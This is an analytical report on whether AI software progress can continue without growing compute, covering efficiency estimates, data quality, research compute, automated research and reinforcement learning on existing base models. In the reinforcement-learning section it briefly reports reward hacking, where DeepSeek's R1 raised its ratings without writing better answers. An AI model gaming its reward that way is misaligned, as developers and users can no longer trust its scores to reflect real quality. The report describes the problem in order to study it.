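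Byrnes gives this agreement less weight. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes engineering that only keeps chips as busy as before while clusters grow, and outsiders already count that growth as extra compute. Scher and the 2025 paper both rely on Epoch AI's compute figures, so the published estimates are not fully independent. These data seem to support "several times a year" at most, and a rate below twofold a year is hard to exclude.

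### Better data instead of better algorithms

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't that different. Byrnes similarly guesses that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, leaving aside the transformer itself and the better balance between model size and data.

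Part of the explanation may be scale-dependent innovations. Another part is better training data, an explanation Ho takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Early models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter and reorder the text, pay experts to write examples, and train on material written by other AI models, including stronger ones. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of eight in the 600-fold saving to better data and a factor of five to better learning algorithms, though he chose the numbers to show that his account could fit the total.

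It is hard to separate the effects of better data and better methods, because the two tend to arrive together. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter credited DeepMind's methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as many books. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate the two in 2024 either, since their equation gives the same result whether the data got better or the algorithms learned more from it. The distinction is also partly a matter of definition, because filtering a trillion words of training data takes an algorithm.

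The data explanation fits some estimates better than others. Better training text should help a lot on benchmarks, but Byrnes argues that it helps only slightly with predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text, which is what the 2024 paper measured. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress, so it isn't clear that data can account for everything.

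Good data costs money. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Ho puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions. That spending includes RL environments, meaning the practice tasks on which a model trains and the software that scores them. The estimates in the table leave it out because they count only FLOP. If better data produced much of the measured gain, laboratories have been buying part of their software progress, and a shortage of capital could cut their data budgets as well as their chip budgets. The data budget is probably the smaller of the two, given the size of Anthropic's compute bill. A follower may need to spend very little on data, since some of the best collections of text are public.

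### Progress at the frontier on fixed compute

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year, a laboratory has six times the effective compute on the same chips, but how much its models improve depends on how much capability the extra compute adds. In the equation from the 2025 paper, the yearly gain is k × ln 6, or about 0.3 units. The frontier in the same data rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. So if software had improved at the same pace with training compute fixed, the frontier would have moved a little over half as fast. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for the yearly gain on fixed compute, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the frontier's actual pace.

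A faster fall in the compute needed for a given capability can even be a bad sign. With the k from Llama 2, compute needs fall fourfold a year and capability on fixed compute rises by 0.26 units. With the k from Llama 3.1, compute needs fall twentyfold, but capability rises by only 0.40 units. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so matching even a modest software improvement would take an enormous amount of compute. Very high estimates such as Scher's may therefore partly reflect weak returns to compute, and someone who hears "sixtyfold" could easily expect too much from a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

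The calculation also assumes that a saving found at one model size holds at every other size. The 2025 paper had too little data to check this. The 2024 paper implies that software progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but no comparison in its data shows a gain anywhere near that large. It found no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. Whether savings found in small models hold in larger ones is just as uncertain, for the reasons behind the catch-up view.

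Over the same nine years, the compute laboratories actually used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in next-word prediction to this growth and 5–40% to algorithms. Even the 0.3 units a year comes from a period of growing compute, so if the dependence view is right, it would shrink on a fixed stock of chips.

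## Whether software progress needs growing compute

The view that software progress depends on growing compute combines two separate problems. When compute stops growing, the savings from scale-dependent innovations stop growing too, and researchers may be unable to run enough experiments to find new methods. One problem might severely slow a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips while the other barely affects it, because a method that works best in very large runs can still take little compute to discover.

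### Savings that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues first tested the small changes developers have made to language models over the past decade. They took a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), swapped one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed error in predicting text. A newer optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, cut the compute by a factor of 1.67. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut it by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of marking word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

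These savings overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives a factor of 3.55, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the old engine alone could explain because the other parts don't suit it.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text. In both designs the error fell smoothly as compute rose:

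**error above the floor = a × compute^(−s)**

The floor is the error that remains however much compute a model gets, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The larger s is, the faster the error falls as compute grows. The transformer's s was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the LSTM falls further behind with more compute. At equal error, the transformer's compute saving over the LSTM grows roughly as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093, or 0.28. The saving therefore about doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

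| Level of compute | Transformer's saving over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9× | Measured |
| Harder target, still within the experiments | 29× | Measured |
| Notable models of 2017 | About 77× | Extrapolated |
| Notable models of 2023, about 10²² FLOP | 352× | Extrapolated |

The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of text. The older rule put most of any extra compute into size. In 2022 a study known as Chinchilla found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the older rule's error partly to the small models it was derived from, and the two rules work about equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer rule saved a factor of 3.7 in compute at 2023 levels, assuming that developers had followed the older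 one.

Together, the changes that save the same proportion at any scale add only a factor of 2.6 after allowing for overlap. The total saving between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 10.4 of these, or 88%.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to a plain transformer. If a lab kept training at 10²² FLOP, even the gain over the LSTM would stay at about 350-fold.

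Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares software progress with growing and fixed compute, using an earlier version of the same research that ran to 2025. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. A laboratory with fixed compute could expect even slower progress from now on, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, a one-time advance.

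### Extrapolating from tiny models

The largest transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by their size and the amount of text. The figure of 352 applies to runs tens of thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slopes would change it a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they did not hold that error fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though most of those curves would no longer fit the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case.

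The curves fit the data closely, so the main risk to the result is that the researchers tuned some designs better than others. Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have closed some of the gap. They could also hardly get an older optimiser to work beyond a certain batch size, although other researchers had got it to nearly match the newer one with the right settings.

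The estimate has some independent support at 2017 levels of compute. In 2024, Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a 60-fold saving, and another group estimated 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. There is no comparable check for 2023. The direction of the result seems fairly safe, but the 3,360-fold total and the 88% are rough guesses.

Forethought thinks the share could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each word, as a constant saving of about 2-fold. Two other studies found that the saving grows with compute, though they disagree on its size. One put it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

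Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, and a September 2026 experiment suggests that this is a large omission. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual threefold estimate.

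Data gains that appear in such small runs don't need growing compute, which supports the substitution view, but they may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that a small model needs carefully selected text because it has little capacity, while a very large one does better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at small scale and hurt at large scale. If this pattern holds, developers with the least compute would gain the most from data improvements.

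Patel and Han also argue that much model research was meant less to save FLOP than to make larger training runs possible. Bigger runs fail in new ways, such as when training becomes unstable or the chips run out of memory, and researchers spent much of their effort fixing these problems. If runs stopped growing, that work would lose much of its value, though some researchers could turn to improving models of the existing size.

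### What it costs to find a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and, where he could, worked out how much hardware the researchers had.

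Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a large model's training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s for a short time.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap at the capacity of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even in a capital shortage, any leading laboratory would have far more than eight chips.

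Even the transformer, the most important scale-dependent innovation, came out of experiments that used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 25% utilisation, that much compute costs about $90 today. The transformer's advantage grew with scale but was already large in those experiments. Nobody knows how many other methods would look useless in runs that small.

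Barnett acknowledges that his totals leave out a great deal. They cover only published experiments, so they omit failed ideas and most of the later checks that a method still works in large models. The University of Chicago team included such checks in its less reassuring review. Barnett also had no access to the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Final training runs account for only a small share of R&D compute spending, which is hard to explain if new methods take so little compute to develop. Laboratories may need most of the rest for failures and large-scale checks, or they may use it because they have it. Barnett points out that researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

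The trend favors the substitution view less than the caps do. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year while compute per dollar grew about 1.3-fold, so the compute bill for a typical innovation nearly doubled every year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs a little over $2 million on the same assumptions. That is 10 to 100 times less than a frontier training run used in 2025. If the requirement kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the 2025 frontier level two and a half to five years after 2028. A laboratory stuck at 2025 levels could therefore pay for the typical new method until the early 2030s, but it could afford fewer of them each year.

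### When experiments are the only input

Whitfill and colleagues derived their forecast from two short equations, in which Y is the time horizon, A the software gain, C training compute and E experiment compute:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents λ and β have the same meaning as before. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the equations lead to

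**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute**

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and in an appendix they take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier research on OpenAI.

With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the software gain A grows about 3.7-fold a year and the time horizon doubles roughly every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes nearly 14 months to double. If compute doesn't grow, software still improves, but only by the same absolute amount each year when β is 1. After three years, A would be about 5 times its starting value instead of about 50 times, and the time horizon would have doubled instead of growing 40-fold. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast for month-long tasks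 slips from 2029 to 2033.

The result rests on their assumption that only experiment compute produces better algorithms, which they chose partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. They tested how time horizon responds to training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the methods stay nearly the same while compute varies. The time horizon rose with compute at a fairly steady rate over about four orders of magnitude. The rise slowed a little at the highest compute levels, and allowing for that makes the delays longer. This test does not show whether researchers could make progress with fewer experiments.

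Adding human researchers to the model changes little when their number grows at its usual pace. Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight, α, of 0.67 in the research process and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without researchers in the model. Automated researchers could multiply much faster, but in the version of the model where they do, progress accelerates with a fixed stock of chips only if α × λ ÷ β exceeds 1, and these values give 0.64.

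### How far researchers can stand in for chips

That last calculation assumes labour can replace experiments at a fixed, moderate rate. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If research labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory doing the same amount of research will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two replace each other easily, and when it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

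Take a laboratory whose research effort depends equally on researchers and compute, and give it more researchers but no more chips. The standard formula is

**effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

where compute, researchers and effort all start at 1. For σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of compute times researchers.

| Researchers multiplied by | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
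|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.0 |

The dispute about automated research on a fixed stock of chips could depend entirely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research effort. If σ is 2, a thousand times as many researchers would increase it 266-fold.

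In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labor can easily substitute for each other.

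But frontier models also grew enormously over those years. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests they had no good alternative. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as the number of frontier-sized experiments it would support, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

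Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, one per laboratory per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This especially weakens the estimate near zero, because it keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run constant throughout the data. The higher estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they used only data from 2020 onward.

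The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. This doesn't work in the version of the model with frontier-sized experiments, because better software improves the experiment and the frontier run equally, so a full-size test still takes as many chips as before. Getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would help. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips give them a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed ability to make such predictions doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, according to Whitfill and Wu, but one that kept improving could.

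### AI researchers on scarce compute

Supporters of the substitution view can therefore reply that AI researchers needn't run more experiments if they choose them better. These researchers could think longer before each test, drop weak ideas sooner and get more from small runs. So far there is only indirect evidence on whether they would be good enough at this.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to measure the feedback from AI to AI research. It gives a condition for progress to speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The product of three quantities must be greater than 1: the software progress from a given rise in research effort, which is close to Eth and Davidson's r; the rise in research effort from more capable AI; and the rise in capability from better software.

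GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch AI index. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each further point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain would make it four times as productive. The gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out an acceleration in the near future. But their estimate depends on gains reported by engineers at laboratories whose compute was growing fast. The gain could well be lower on a fixed stock of chips, and they name experiment compute as one of the inputs that could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

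AI systems that do research also need chips to run, and those chips are then unavailable for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute laboratories devote to running AI for research.

The laboratories are more optimistic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. The company expects the trend, if it continues far enough and "given enough compute", to lead to a system that can design its own successor. Anthropic knows its own research best, but it has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Its compute is also growing, so the speedup doesn't show what would happen without that growth, and its forecast is conditional on having enough compute.

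*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinitely fast. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. However, one of the two feedback loops behind the result is economic, with higher output paying for more research. A laboratory that can't raise money would lose much of the benefit from that loop unless its own revenue filled the gap.

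Automated research might help some kinds of software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, as with code that makes a model run faster, than in the design of new architectures. If training depends on two processes that each take half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, total efficiency roughly doubles but can't rise much further until the other improves. Smaller gains in architecture design would matter because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the largest past gain came from a new architecture.

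Better data may be a more promising target. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Dwarkesh Podcast cites, notes that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find by changing the text, training a model, and seeing how it performs. Small runs are enough for a first test, though a laboratory would still have to check that the gain holds in a large model. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han compared are also selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from selecting from it again are limited.

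## Reinforcement learning on models that already exist

Better pretraining text helps only laboratories that can afford to pretrain again. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only an existing base model, and it has produced some large gains for little money, partly because laboratories had hardly used it on language models before.

### The training loop

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually plain version of the method. To make R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1, the company took the V3 base model and repeated these steps:

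1. Pick 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a number as its answer or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each question, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), and later to 65,536.
3. Score each attempt automatically. A correct final answer earns a point, and so does setting the reasoning apart from the answer in the required format.
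4. Compare each attempt with the others at the same question: **advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the model may move in one step.
6. Start again with the adjusted model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all of them follow the format, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody had to write out worked solutions, since the program needs only the final answer or a set of tests.

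Writing the attempts usually takes most of the chip time, since the model produces them one token at a time. Laboratories therefore often use one group of chips to write attempts and another to adjust the parameters. In the simplest arrangement, each group spends time waiting for the other. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that training reached about the same final performance with much less compute when the first group wrote continuously and received new parameters as soon as they were ready.

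The loop needs no new pretraining because it only adjusts parameters that pretraining already set. The model's grasp of language, knowledge of facts and rough ability to attempt maths problems all come from the base model. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Khatri and colleagues estimate at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain V3.

### What laboratories have gained on an old base

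At the start of RL, the V3 base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and by the end R1-Zero solved 77.9%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of RL, because the base model had not yet been trained to answer questions. R1-Zero also wrote much longer solutions, and its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, so part of the gain requires extra compute each time the model answers a question.

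R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base and alternated two kinds of training. It trained the base on a few thousand worked examples, ran RL, trained on about 800,000 further examples (three-quarters of them correct solutions sampled from its own RL-trained model), and ran RL again. The scores after each stage show where the gains came from:

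| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | First examples | First RL | 800,000 examples | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
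| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

By the end of training, maths scores had almost stopped improving, while contest programming scores were still rising quickly. A good part of the code-editing gain came from ordinary training on examples. R1 ended with the same level of factual knowledge as R1-Zero. DeepSeek admits that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because testing a repair to a large program takes so long that the company had done little RL on such tasks.

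DeepSeek used V3's design for R1, an updated R1, V3.1 and V3.2, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Its first new architecture was V4, released as a preview in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. Models that share a design can still have different base parameters, and DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) tests a separate base model for V3.2. The sequence therefore shows how long one design stayed useful, but not how much RL alone achieved.

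The summer 2026 refresh of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, is a cleaner case because DeepSeek kept the architecture and number of parameters the same and put the model through a new round of post-training. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 40 to 50, passing the much larger V4-Pro at 44, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line, it rose from 61.8% to 82.7%. V4-Pro had not received the new post-training, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller base model was as good as the larger one. DeepSeek usually combines RL with training on examples and distillation between its own models, but it hasn't disclosed what it changed or what data it used, so RL's share of the gain is unknown.

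Even so, a ten-point gain in a few months without a larger model is the best recent evidence that RL and related methods can substitute for pretraining. The gain was not at the frontier, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same index and the refreshed Flash roughly tied with Google's and OpenAI's cheaper models.

Closed laboratories disclose less about which base models they use. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord infers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was "likely derived" from Sonnet 3.6, though both models are now old. He finds that Sonnet 3.6 scored only slightly below Sonnet 3.7's trend for answers of the same length, and that most of the newer model's advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5's heavy post-training also suggests that OpenAI reused an existing base, but does not establish it.

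### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how RL gains grow with compute, spending more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its success on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

**success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. One set of their tests gave a B of about 2. At that value, a run gets 80% of the possible gain when it uses twice C_mid, 94% at four times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. To check the curve, they fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and found that the second half followed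 it closely.

The ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A different formula for updating the parameters, larger batches and longer attempts also raised it. How the researchers averaged and rescaled the scores mostly affected how fast the model reached it. After they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, undoing any one of them barely lowered the ceiling. This suggests the easy gains from better methods overlap, much as the small improvements to transformers do.

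Using a bigger model mattered more. A version of Meta's Llama 4 with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the RL compute, and its ceiling was much higher. Some methods that looked good in short runs fell behind in long ones. Supporters of the dependence view expect this problem when compute for experiments is scarce. The fitted curve eases it, because a researcher can judge a method from a run that uses a sixth of the compute of the largest one.

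Newer work suggests that the ceiling may not matter soon. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which success rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. Both fit the data almost perfectly, because the flat top of the S appears only late in training, at more compute than most developers can spend. Khatri's largest run trained a small model for about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used on R1-Zero, which has 37 billion active parameters, and Khatri's chips were newer. Most large models are probably well short of the flat part.

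The same agreement makes planning harder, because early in a run a laboratory can't tell from the curve how far away the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that forecasts of maths scores and average scores are reliable up to about twice the compute already used, while forecasts for coding and planning are more scattered. A laboratory deciding whether to bet on RL for the next two years would want forecasts that extend much further.

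### When RL stops being cheap

If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount of performance, how far RL can go depends on the size of that gain. Ord estimates it from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. A hundredfold increase in RL compute took o1 from about 33% to 66% on AIME problems, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used for each answer took it from about 20% to 80%. RL therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so ten times as much RL had about the same effect as three times as much inference.

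One reason could be that the model learns little from each calculation in RL. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token, whereas an RL attempt of ten thousand tokens may yield only one signal, right or wrong. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Using this slope and two older estimates of how inference compares with training, he estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute. Several steps in that calculation are weak, but the result would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for such an improvement to be affordable.

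RL was still a bargain at first, because laboratories started from almost nothing. The cost of another tenfold increase depends on how RL compares with pretraining:

| RL compute so far, relative to pretraining | RL compute after a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5× |

The middle column matters most for a laboratory that already has its base model. Going from 1% to 10% takes a tenth of a pretraining run, while going from 10% to 100% takes as much as the pretraining run the laboratory was trying to avoid and brings no larger an improvement.

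RL compute rose quickly through the range in this table. It increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to Khatri and colleagues. A chart from xAI suggests Grok 4's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute in July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. Ord's October 2025 essay allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase, and his revision a month later for one or two. Labs publish little about RL compute, so it is hard to know how much of that increase is still available a year later.

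The frontier has kept moving since Ord wrote, and GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of the models in his charts, but this doesn't refute him because the leading laboratories' compute kept growing too. A fairer objection is that his slope comes from one company's charts, mostly on one kind of maths test. He notes that rival models perform about as well as OpenAI's and takes this as a sign that nobody's RL scales notably better, but this evidence is indirect. Better methods can also get more improvement from each FLOP. The change in arithmetic that lifted Khatri's ceiling needed hardly any extra compute, and a laboratory short of money would look for fixes like that before it paid for more RL, though some of them work only once.

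### Tasks that a program can score

RL can only improve what the laboratory can score. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on roughly 80,000 questions in maths, programming, science and logic, but left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't easily check them. Writing is even harder to score, so DeepSeek used a second model to rate helpfulness. The longer R1 trained on these ratings, the more likely it was to get higher scores without writing better answers, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the ratings only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage.

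By 2026 DeepSeek was also training models on tasks without a checkable answer. It had V4 itself mark answers against written criteria, and used RL to make it a better marker. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this gives robust scores with few human judgements. The refreshed V4-Flash also did well in comparisons of work from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, which a simple answer key couldn't have marked. Progress on such tasks is uneven, though. On a test of multi-step customer service in banking, V4-Flash improved by about 8 percentage points but still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

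Tasks also cost money to build. An agent learning to repair software needs a working copy of the program, the right tools, and tests that catch bad repairs, all set up again for each attempt. DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of these isolated environments at once. It hasn't published what they cost, but Ho includes such environments in the leading laboratories' large data budgets.

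Some of this is cheaper than it sounds. DeepSeek had one of its older models write tests for more than 7,000 programming-contest problems, then used people's past submissions to discard the bad tests. The limits it describes for its environments are mostly ordinary processor time and memory, which are easier to buy than AI chips. A laboratory can also reuse tasks. Khatri and colleagues went through the same 53,000 maths problems many times, although they got better results when they dropped each problem once the model solved it nine times out of ten. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so someone has to supply harder ones.

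Task building might therefore be a smaller obstacle than chips for a laboratory that already has a collection of tasks. A laboratory that is starting late, or that wants to move from contest problems into office work, could spend much of its pretraining savings on building them.

### What the base model allows

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. They usually test this by asking the base model the same question many times. If it finds the right answer in even one of 64 attempts, it could already solve the problem in some sense. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

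**1 − (1 − p)^k**

where p is the chance of success on a single try. A base that solves a problem one time in 20 will solve it at least once in 64 tries with a probability of about 96%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied the test to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of school maths problems. It selected 29 problems that the base model got wrong on its standard answer and the RL-trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper concludes that short RL runs mostly teach the model to lay out its answers in a way that brings out what it can already do, and that longer runs add a modest improvement in reasoning. The sample and the model are very small and the problems are easy, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

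*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites findings that standard RL often raised a model's success rate on the first try without increasing the number of problems it could solve in many tries, and sometimes reduced that number. This may be because RL needs successful attempts to reinforce. If the base model solves a problem one time in 20, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is under 2%, so RL has the least to reinforce on the problems where a better model is most needed.

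There is also evidence that RL can go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that the right sequence of training problems can take a model past what its base could solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites an earlier project, ProRL, whose researchers claimed that long training let a model solve some problems that its base had failed even after many attempts. ProRL used about 16,000 chip-hours on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a very large amount of RL for a model that small. If new abilities appear only at that intensity, a lab with a tight budget may be unable to produce them in a large model.

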